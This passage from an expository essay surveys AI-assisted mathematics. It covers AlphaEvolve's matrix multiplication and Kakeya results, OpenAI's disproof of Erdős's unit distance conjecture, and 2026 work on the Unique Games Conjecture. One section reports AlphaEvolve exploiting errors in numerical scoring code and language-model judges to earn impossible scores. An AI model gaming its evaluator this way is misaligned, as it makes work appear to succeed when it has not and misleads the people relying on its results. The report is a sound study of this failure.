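AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each entry in the product of two 2 × 2 matrices A and B is a sum of two products, such as c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The usual method therefore needs eight products for the four entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven:

| Product | Formula |
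|---|---|
| p₁ | a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) |
| p₂ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ |
| p₃ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ |
| p₄ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) |
| p₅ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) |
| p₆ | a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) |
| p₇ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) |

Adding p₁ and p₂ gives c₁₂, because the unwanted term a₁₁b₂₂ cancels. The other entries are c₂₁ = p₃ + p₆, c₁₁ = p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − p₂ and c₂₂ = p₁ + p₅ + p₇ − p₃.

The formulas also work when each a and b is a matrix. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven products of blocks, each requiring seven products of numbers, for a total of 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which have the form x + y√−1. People already knew methods with fewer than 49 products, but those do not work on blocks, so they cannot speed up the multiplication of larger matrices.

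A method that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with r products can multiply n × n matrices with about n^(log₄ r) products if it treats them as blocks within blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this gives:

| Method | Products for 4 × 4 | Exponent | Products for 4,096 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | 3 | 68.7 billion |
| Strassen | 49 | 2.8074 | 13.8 billion |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 2.7925 | 12.2 billion |

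AlphaEvolve's method uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's at this size, not counting additions. The saving did not at first help with real numbers, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Mathematicians know methods with much lower exponents, but they are impractical.

### Splitting a tensor

AlphaEvolve was given the problem in a form mathematicians had long used, which describes matrix multiplication by a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional table of numbers. Each cell stands for one entry of A, one entry of B and one entry of the result. It holds a 1 if the product of the first two is one of the terms added to get the third, and a 0 otherwise. For 4 × 4 matrices, the table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, and 64 of them hold a 1.

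Each product in a method like Strassen's corresponds to a simple table made from three lists of weights. For p₁, the first list selects a₁₁, the second gives b₁₂ a weight of 1 and b₂₂ a weight of −1, and the third adds the product to c₁₂ and c₂₂. Each cell's value is the product of three weights, one from each list. If 48 such tables add up exactly to the multiplication table, they describe a correct method with 48 products. The *rank* of the tensor is the smallest number of simple tables that add up to it.

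This formulation turns inventing an algorithm into a numerical problem. A candidate with 48 products has 48 lists for each of A, B and the result, which makes 2,304 adjustable numbers. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that sets these numbers at random and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the mismatch with the target. The evaluator ran each evolved version from many random starts and scored it on the lowest number of products it reached and how often it reached that number. To rule out small numerical errors, the evaluator rounded every value to a whole or half number before checking the sum.

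Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the winning program took 15 rewrites. The new code added random noise, sometimes replaced values with random ones, and penalised values far from the nearest whole or half number. These changes to the search were substantial, but the published code shows that the starting program already used complex numbers. So people had already chosen the goal, the form of a solution and the kind of number that made this solution possible.

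Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 54 combinations of matrix sizes. It matched the best known number of products in 38, lowered it in 14 and needed more in two. For a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix, it reduced the number from 66 to 63. For two 6 × 6 matrices, it needed 156 products, while a known method uses 153. Most of the results came from the simple starting program, but for some sizes the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to it.

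### What happened to the 48 products

The complex numbers soon turned out to be unnecessary. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic used the fact that AB = (AV)(V⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix V in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). Changes of this kind alter a method's coefficients but not its number of products. The three researchers found a change that turns all of AlphaEvolve's complex coefficients into fractions, so the method also saves products for real matrices. The same approach worked for the method with 63 products.

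*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), describes a version that accumulates smaller rounding errors. They found it by numerical optimisation and random walks through the equivalent methods. They also note that an earlier announcement described a similar result with 48 products, but nobody can rewrite that one without complex numbers. The number of products therefore understates how useful AlphaEvolve's version was, though this became clear only after people had worked on it.

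Researchers know less about why the method works. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* lists 64 symmetries, each of which rearranges the 48 products. Strassen's method and several others also have symmetries, which mathematicians have used to rebuild some of those methods from simpler parts. Dumas and colleagues write that the structural origins of these symmetries remain unclear. An explanation that led to good methods for matrices of other sizes would be much closer to a new concept than the list of 48 products.

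*The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists finding a method with 47 multiplications as an open problem. DeepMind's AlphaTensor program found such a method in 2022 for arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, but it does not carry over to ordinary numbers. Epoch AI warns that more computing power might solve the problem without yielding any mathematical insight.

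Strassen's result changed how people thought about matrix multiplication because it was the first method to need fewer than about n³ steps. AlphaEvolve reduced a multiplication count within the line of research that followed. Its method is correct and reusable, but reading all 48 products does not teach a person how to find them.

### Sets with a line in every direction

Besides matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, two mathematicians from outside the company, suggested and helped formulate most of the problems where it made improvements.

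Both then worked on a larger study, *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which reports results on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions for most of the problems, improved on them for several, and fell short of them for some. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most.

In some cases AlphaEvolve found a formula that works for infinitely many inputs. One example is the problem of making a *Kakeya set*, a set that contains a whole line in every possible direction, as small as possible. The set lies in a grid with p values in each coordinate, where p is a prime number and lines wrap around the edges. The cap set problem uses such a grid with p = 3.

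The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would build a Kakeya set for any p, and scored each program by the average size of its sets over many primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the grid's 125 points.

A reader can follow why it works. Call a number a square if it is the remainder of some whole number's square after division by p, and let g = (p − 1)/4. Most of the set consists of the points (x, y, z) for which these two numbers are both squares:

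x² + y + z + g and x² + y − z + g

About half of all remainders are squares, so about a quarter of the points pass both tests, which accounts for the term ¼p³. Along a line, y and z change by fixed amounts whenever x increases by 1. For each direction, some starting point makes both expressions perfect squares for every x, just as x² + 6x + 9 always equals (x + 3)², so every point on that line belongs to the set. Two smaller pieces of the set cover the directions in which x stays the same.

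The evaluator could test only finitely many primes, so the formula still needed a general proof. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived the formula for the set's size and proved it. AlphaProof, another Google system, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The theorem is a small advance. The best earlier construction had the same terms in p³ and p², so the new one improves only the remainder. Conditions on squares were already a familiar tool. After a simple change of variables, AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional set matches a published construction everywhere except in one three-dimensional part of the grid. The researchers had not shown AlphaEvolve the publication, but its language model may have learned from it in training.

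A related problem led to a newer idea, with more help from people. For every point of the grid, a *Nikodym set* contains some line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. AlphaEvolve built promising sets in three dimensions from complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces, added an argument from probability and got a smaller set than any known before. Tao developed the details in a separate paper. As with the symmetry in FunSearch's program, people found the useful concept in an example the machine had produced.

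### A record without an explanation

Another of the 67 problems produced a much larger numerical improvement but no comparable idea. The goal is to find a probability distribution for which the sum of two independent draws has a density as close to flat as possible. If h is the density of the sum, the score is the integral of h² divided by the highest value of h. A perfectly flat density scores 1. If both numbers are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the density of their sum is a triangle and scores ⅔.

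The best known score was 0.8892. A quick experiment with AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.8962, and two other researchers, Boyer and Li, then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. The team then ran AlphaEvolve for longer. After a few hours it also found that gradient-based methods worked well on this problem, and it eventually reached 0.961 with a step function with 50,000 steps.

This closes almost two thirds of the gap between the old record and 1, but the function is so irregular that it is hard even to plot. Georgiev and colleagues expect more steps to give a higher score. They do not identify a pattern that would show what the best function looks like or whether a score of 1 can be reached.

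The size of an improvement is therefore a poor guide to whether it contains an idea. The Kakeya construction changed only the least important part of a formula, yet a person can learn it in a few minutes. The task the team set is probably a better guide. For the Kakeya problem, they required a single program that worked for many primes, which favours a compact rule, whereas a step function could score well without following any rule.

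The two ways of asking also gave different results on a single problem, the *Kakeya needle problem*. The goal is to arrange n thin triangles that point in different directions so that together they cover as little area as possible. For particular values of n, AlphaEvolve found irregular-looking arrangements that beat a construction by the mathematician Keich within an hour or two. When the researchers asked for a short, readable rule for any n, its rules did worse than Keich's for large n. The rules improved only after the prompt suggested Keich's construction as a starting point.

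The researchers also got more broadly applicable programs when they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small cases.

### Hints from experts

Expert advice helped a lot on other problems too. A *difference basis* is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for n = 6. The aim is to minimise the square of the set's size divided by n, which for this set is 16/6, or about 2.667. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers with n = 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat this alone, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers supplied code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction.

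A hint can help AlphaEvolve even if it doesn't include a method. For Nikodym sets in a plane grid with q values per coordinate, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) of the q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to do it. AlphaEvolve immediately found much better sets and eventually matched the known size.

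The target's effect is surprising if AlphaEvolve was already trying to get the best score it could. The most likely explanation is that the target led the language model to abandon one family of constructions and try another. Knowing that a better answer exists is useful, but nobody knows this for a truly open problem.

Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert on the problem. It tended to keep the gist of the expert's advice and make the most of it. They credit their best results to combining human expertise with computation.

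Two papers from 2026 describe a similar division of labour. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that guided it towards valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report needing only a few hours, probably because many of their problems already came with a precise quantity to optimise. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, where the task is to speed up calculations on encrypted data on Google's chips, people again provide the instructions, the first program and the evaluator.

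### Programs that exploited the evaluator

An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried involved integrals of a function that AlphaEvolve could choose freely, and their scoring code estimated these integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the estimates to get scores that no function can really have.

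The researchers call this cheating and saw it on other problems too. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks only 1,000 points, a function that dips below zero between them will pass. Some evaluators also relied on the judgement of cheap language models, which programs could exploit too.

Better evaluators can close many of these gaps. For a function with fixed-width steps, a program can calculate the integrals exactly, and the researchers say they would use such functions if they tried the first problem again. The matrix evaluator avoided the difficulty by rounding the coefficients and then checking the whole tensor. Some evaluators had the opposite fault and drew AlphaEvolve towards trivial solutions.

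These exploits were unexpected, but they are not conceptual discoveries, because they depend on mistakes in the scoring code and we learn nothing about the functions from them. They do show how closely AlphaEvolve follows its score. If an evaluator gives no credit for an explanation or a better question, evolution does not select for programs that lead to one.

### The "Move 37 moment"

Hassabis writes that AlphaEvolve "had its own Move 37 moment" when it found the new way to multiply matrices. The comparison is fair in that both results came from a search towards a fixed goal and surprised experts. But move 37 went against a judgement that professionals played by, and players changed their habits afterwards. The method with 48 multiplications broke a 56-year-old record, but it did not contradict any principle that mathematicians relied on and has not yet given them a new one.

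Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were "already within reach of current mathematics" but would have taken people too much time and effort to find, because each requires the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new and deep insight. In Boden's terms, they describe a system for combination and exploration.

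Their account fits the evidence better. The Kakeya sets combine familiar conditions on squares, and the record for difference bases builds on a classical construction. Other systems can also reach many of the same results. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar open-source system, reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

The best argument for a more generous reading is that AlphaEvolve changes how it searches. It can replace the method in its starting program with one that nobody suggested, as it did when it switched to gradients, and so find candidates that the original program would never have found. This gives it more freedom than FunSearch had inside its skeleton. But people still chose the goal and the form of the answer, and most of the new methods the researchers describe were standard techniques or adjustments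 to them.

Georgiev and colleagues suggest using AlphaEvolve's failures as well as its successes. If it made no progress on a problem after a broad search, mathematicians could label the problem "AlphaEvolve-hard". The label could help people decide where to look for new ideas, but it would be weak evidence that a problem needs one, since a poor evaluator or a missing hint can also cause a failure.

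## The unit distance counterexample of May 2026

Every AlphaEvolve result started from a quantity that a program could score. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved one of Paul Erdős's best-known conjectures without such a score. The model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, and OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

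### Erdős's grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For five points, the maximum is seven. No one knows how to find the exact maximum for large n, so mathematicians ask how fast it grows as n increases.

A row of n points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 pairs at distance one. A square grid has more, especially if its spacing is less than one unit. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* uses a 16 × 16 grid as an example. If the spacing is 1/5, a point three steps across and four steps up is one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5². A spacing of 1/√65 puts points one unit away in even more directions, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

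| Spacing | Neighbours one unit away in an endless grid | Pairs in the 16 × 16 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 |
| 1/5 | 12 | 976 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 |

The last spacing gives fewer pairs than the second because more of the neighbours fall outside the grid, so it would do better in a larger one. By choosing a good spacing for each size, Erdős obtained n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent approaches 1.

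Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better and that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) tends to 0 as n grows. The number of pairs would then stay below n^1.01, or n raised to any other fixed exponent above 1, once n is large enough. OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed δ above 0, there are arbitrarily large sets with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The best known upper limit, n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

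To see why the grid's exponent falls, we can write the point a steps across and b steps up as the *Gaussian integer* a + bi, where i = √−1. Some primes split into two Gaussian integer factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives neighbours for 65 = 5 × 13. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i.

Each further prime that splits doubles the number of neighbours. But a prime p also makes the steps longer, and the grid needs about p times as many points to hold them. The small primes soon run out, so each doubling multiplies the number of points needed by more than the last one did. If every doubling required only 100 times as many points, the grid would have about n^1.15 pairs and the conjecture would be false.

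### Using the same primes in more dimensions

The model's construction reuses the same small primes in larger number systems instead of adding new primes. A *number field* extends the fractions with solutions of polynomial equations, and its *degree* is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. The numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions, form a field of degree 2. Adding √3 gives the numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3, which form a field of degree 4. In this larger field, 13 splits into four factors that form two mirror-image pairs, so it gives 2 × 2 choices instead of the two it gives in the smaller field. In a suitable field of degree 2f, it gives 2^f.

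The numbers of degree 4 with whole-number coefficients form a grid in four dimensions. Each is also a complex number, so it corresponds to a point in the plane. The construction takes a bounded piece of such a grid in 2f dimensions and plots its points in the plane, where two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1.

Suppose this construction gives n points, where n is at most A^f, and the points have at least B^f neighbours each on average, with A and B fixed and B above 1. The number of unit-distance pairs is then at least about n^(1 + log B/log A). This exponent does not depend on f, so it stays above 1 as the sets grow.

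In most number fields, a prime factors into *ideals*, which are sets that behave like factors, rather than into numbers, and a product of ideals may not correspond to any single number. The proof gets around this by sorting the products into h classes, where h is the class number. At least one class contains at least 1/h of the products, and comparing the products in that class gives elements of the field with absolute value 1.

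The other obstacle is that h can grow faster than the number of choices. The proof needs an infinite sequence of fields in which h grows by at most a fixed factor per dimension while the chosen primes keep splitting. Number theorists could already build such sequences, called infinite class field towers, using a 1964 theorem of Golod and Shafarevich.

### Old tools and a new use

Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the proof's ingredients to earlier work. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes for a different purpose. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make infinitely many primes split in a tower. Others had used towers to design codes and pack spheres in many dimensions, problems where high-dimensional grids are an obvious thing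 to try.

The new step was to let the degree of the number field grow in a problem about the plane. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people had overlooked this because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one larger field and take more and more of its numbers. Every choice of field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggested that a sequence of ever larger fields would do better.

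Small examples would not have suggested the counterexample either. Understanding AI shows a set of 1,345 points built in a similar way that has 5,916 pairs at unit distance, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. The simplified proof guarantees an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. An evaluator that counted pairs in sets of manageable size would have scored the square grid higher, so a search like AlphaEvolve's would probably have moved away from the counterexample.

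OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's written reasoning. In one passage, the model writes that the enormous degree of some examples may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar, another of the nine, observes that the model spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample, although experts believed the conjecture. The model went through many ideas quickly and became methodical once it reached the crucial one.

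OpenAI later ran the model repeatedly, and even with the largest computing budget it solved the problem only about half the time, according to Understanding AI. The mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint.

### What mathematicians made of it

Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening adjusting his view of the world. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof seemed to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

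Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, one hint would be to look for a counterexample, and another would be to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guesses that the full set is fairly short, though he calls this wild speculation. He thinks it is shorter than the set for Guth and Katz's solution of a related distance problem, a solution that brought several unexpected ideas into geometry.

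Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample using number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He also warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, writes that to find the construction, a person would have had to work seriously on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be useful, and know the relevant theory. He gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether we now understand discrete geometry better. The construction shows that number theory can contribute more to the subject than people suspected, but it adds no powerful geometric tools.

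Melanie Matchett Wood is the most sceptical of the nine. Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier and they had spent as much time looking for one as they later spent on the model's proof. Nobody can test this now, but GPT-5.5's success with a hint makes it more plausible, because being told to look for a counterexample is itself a substantial hint. Wood grants, though, that nobody had a particular reason to bring such a group together.

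Wood also complains that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work and that we can't learn about the failures from a single success. Figures for another system give some idea of how common failures are. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that, in the same month, a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems.

Outside the group, a commenter on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that most colleagues, including specialists in algebraic number theory, found the solution no harder than earlier AI solutions of less famous Erdős problems. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but it agrees with Gowers's guess that the hints would be short. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent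 something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

### How people reused the idea

People soon improved the result. Before the end of May, Sawin (2026) raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) then turned the choice of parameters in Sawin's proof into a numerical optimisation problem, the kind of task that suits a program guided by a score. By July the record was about 1.0358 (Tao 2026, *A digestion of unit distance constructions*).

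*Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) explains the underlying idea with a much simpler example. Adding pairs of numbers from {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} gives 26 different sums, while subtracting them gives 25 different differences. The effect also holds for larger sets. If we replace the numbers with lists of d numbers from the same set, there are 26^d sums and 25^d differences, so the number of sums is the number of differences to the power 1.012, however large d becomes. The unit distance construction similarly turns a small gain per dimension into a fixed gain in the exponent, but it also has to fit the result back into the plane.

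The same idea disproved a version of another Erdős conjecture, the *sum-product conjecture*, which holds that a large set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. For a set of N numbers, at least one of the two counts should be N^(2−o(1)) or more, which is close to the maximum.

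Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed sets of N real numbers whose pairwise sums and products each take at most N^(2−c) distinct values, for a fixed c above 0. An older example, which multiplied a run of consecutive numbers by a short list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, fell short of the maximum by only a logarithmic factor. The four mathematicians replaced both the run and the list with high-dimensional versions in fields of growing degree. They write that OpenAI's result inspired them to try this and that the main ideas of the proof were their own. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one short lemma. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers.

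This argument requires number fields of growing degree. Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, proved that sets of this type obey the conjecture in any single number field. Letting the degree grow is therefore clearly the new step, and it is the same step that earlier attempts on unit distances lacked.

AI systems also took part in the later work. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) uses number fields on a different geometric problem and credits GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive new idea for the final result. Tao describes a construction, found with Anthropic's Mythos model, that uses simpler fields, generated by square roots, and gives a weaker bound. In that construction, both the degree and the number of primes grow. Tao can imagine a history in which someone found this version first and refined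 it into OpenAI's.

Tao credits Cosmin Pohoata with naming the two ways of enlarging a construction. Pohoata calls adding primes "horizontal amplification" and raising the degree "vertical amplification".

### A combination that extended the frame

The result fits Boden's description of combinational creativity, since it joins a question in geometry to tools that number theorists already had. Part of the link already existed too, because Erdős's grid can be read as a construction in the simplest field of this kind. On this view, the model's advantages were wide knowledge and persistence with an approach that people thought unlikely to work.

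But a combination can also change a frame, as the colour count does in the domino puzzle. In the unit distance problem, the model kept the goal but added fields of growing degree to the objects people use to build examples. This brought the sum-product problem for real numbers within reach, and people found the move useful enough to name. So it is reasonable to call the move a modest frame change in discrete geometry, though not in number theory, where it added no new objects.

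The case is stronger than FunSearch's symmetry, which people had to notice in the program themselves. Here, the model's proof contained both the step that others reused and the reasons it works. People simplified the proof considerably, for example through Sawin's observation that a single prime is enough, but they did not have to guess the idea.

Nobody wrote a skeleton for the model or told it whether to prove or disprove the conjecture. The question and its terms still came from Erdős, and it was people who saw that the same idea might settle the sum-product problem.

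## The Unique Games and Riemann hypothesis proofs of 2026

People could read the unit distance proof and identify its new step, but in the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled more famous problems with proofs that are much harder to follow. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude, which consists of about 17 million lines of computer code. A computer has checked both proofs in Lean, so the open question is what ideas they contain.

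### A colouring puzzle with a rule for every border

The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) explains it as a puzzle about colouring a map on which every border has its own rule. Each colour on one side of a border permits exactly one colour on the other, which is why the puzzle is called "unique".

Suppose regions A, B and C can each be red, green or blue, and the colours repeat in that order. B's colour must come one step after A's, C's one step after B's, and A's one step after C's. If A is red, then B is green and C is blue, which also satisfies the third rule. If the third rule instead requires A and C to have the same colour, no colouring satisfies more than two of the three rules.

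A colouring that satisfies every rule is easy to find if one exists. We guess a colour for one region, follow the rules outwards, and try another colour if we meet a contradiction. This stops working when even 1% of the rules have to fail, because a chain of 500 rules then contains about five that fail, and we don't know which.

Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard at this point. For any small ε, there should be a number of colours for which it is *NP-hard* to distinguish maps where some colouring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from maps where no colouring satisfies more than a share ε. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most experts think no such method exists.

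The conjecture matters because it implies exact limits for many practical problems. One is *Max-Cut*, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. A 1995 algorithm always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) reports that researchers had proved only that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 94.1%, is NP-hard. Khot's conjecture implies that 87.8% is the limit.

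### What codes and noise tests do

Researchers prove that the colouring puzzle is hard by translating a problem known to be hard into a map. If the original problem has a solution, some colouring must satisfy nearly all the rules, and if it has none, every colouring must break nearly all of them. But a solution may have millions of parts, and each region of the map holds only one colour.

An *error-correcting code* gets around this by rewriting the solution in a highly redundant form. Each region holds a small piece of the encoded solution, and each rule is a comparison between pieces. Reading a few places is enough to tell whether the whole is roughly consistent.

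The *long code* is a standard example. To encode a choice among 101 options, we list every string of 101 zeros and ones. If the choice is option 7, we record the seventh bit of each string. A *noise test* picks a string at random, flips each bit with a probability of 1%, and compares the recorded values for the old and new strings. If the record follows the code, the two values differ 1% of the time. Someone might cheat by recording each string's *parity*, which is whether it has an odd or even number of ones. Parity changes more than 40% of the time, so the test will usually expose the cheat after a few tries.

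Fei and colleagues write that the long code seemed unable to give the best results for problems such as Max-Cut. Khot, Minzer and others made progress around 2018 with a different code, the *Grassmann code*, which stores bundles of parities. Their work implied that satisfying even a small share of the rules is NP-hard on maps where some colouring satisfies half of them. Proving the conjecture required the same result for maps where some colouring satisfies nearly all of them.

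### A strange code

OpenAI's proof closes this gap with a new code. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, published the first reactions of the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years and is married to Aaronson. She described "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively and different from both the long code and its more compact relative, the short code. She found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without AI help, and she used a model to collect the code's basic properties from claims scattered across the text.

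Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, gives a more detailed description. The construction uses a large space V of binary strings and a nonlinear rule C that decodes each string into a shorter answer. Adding an answer k to a string also adds k to its decoded value:

C(x + k) = C(x) + k

The noise must rarely change the decoded answer, so that an honest player passes the test. But it must also change the output of any sufficiently varied family of linear functions, which are parities of chosen bits, at least one time in eight.

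A majority vote shows how both can happen. Let C give whichever value is more common in a string of 101 bits. Flipping every bit flips the majority, which is the shifting property above. Flipping one random bit always changes the parity of the whole string, but it changes the majority only about 8% of the time. This is because the majority changes only if the other 100 bits are exactly tied. OpenAI's decoder is much more complicated. It is built from nested blocks that multiply pairs of coordinates.

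Xie classes this device as new, meaning that the literature searched contained no precedent for it, although its parts are classical. The verdict is provisional because it came from an AI reading of the manuscript and a limited search. It agrees with Moshkovitz's first impression, which was formed within hours and also with AI help.

Much of the rest of the proof is older than the device. In 2018, researchers proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose but could not fit them into a full proof. The model kept the simpler kind of test and changed the noise, which let it use an existing theorem about the Grassmann code without modifying it. Xie also notes that the conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a different prompt. The model therefore chose the conjecture as a target itself, though Khot had stated it 24 years earlier.

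Nobody seems to have reused the code so far, and it may turn out to be unnecessary. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof with the "half space code", which she considers natural. The 87.8% limit for Max-Cut already doesn't need the proof of the conjecture, because the same release contains a direct proof of the limit, listed in the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

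### The human proof of a related conjecture

Dor Minzer of MIT and the doctoral students Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang had meanwhile proved a related conjecture of Khot's. In a *4-to-1 game*, the colour on one side of a border still determines the colour on the other, but the reverse direction allows four colours. Following the rules outwards now leads to many branches, so the puzzle can be hard even when some colouring satisfies every rule. They proved that finding a colouring that satisfies even a small share of the rules is NP-hard in that case. It follows that colouring a network so that no two linked points match is NP-hard with any fixed number of colours, even when three would be enough. The previous result covered only five colours.

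The earlier work with the Grassmann code started from linear equations. These don't work here because a computer can quickly solve any system of linear equations that has a solution, by eliminating one variable at a time. Fei and colleagues therefore started from quadratic equations, which contain products such as x₁x₂, but the Grassmann code can check only linear conditions.

An obvious remedy is to encode a table of all the products. For x = (1, 0, 1), the table is:

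| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x₃** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The proof compares questions about a full set of variables with questions that leave a few out. Leaving out a variable fills its row and column of the table with zeros. A typical table of zeros and ones has no all-zero row, so the smaller questions cover almost none of the larger ones, and the comparison fails.

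Fei and colleagues then tried sparser tables. Some could not support a test of whether the entries were products, and others allowed a cheating strategy. The version that worked moves this test into a separate middle layer and uses a sparser code from 2023. According to Huxiu, Fei compared the earlier attempts to round and triangular puzzle pieces that would not fit together.

OpenAI's release contains a stronger result, for 2-to-1 games. But the human paper explains why the obvious approaches fail and which obstacle each new part removes, so readers can judge where the parts might be useful again.

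Some of this contrast comes from the time spent on writing. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The three posted a 95-page draft three days later. Huxiu says that parts of it were mostly definitions, theorems and proofs without explanation, and that a polished version followed on 8 October. An unreadable paper can therefore contain ideas that are easy enough to explain. But the three understood their proof when they posted it, whereas nobody understood OpenAI's that well when it appeared.

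### Matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4

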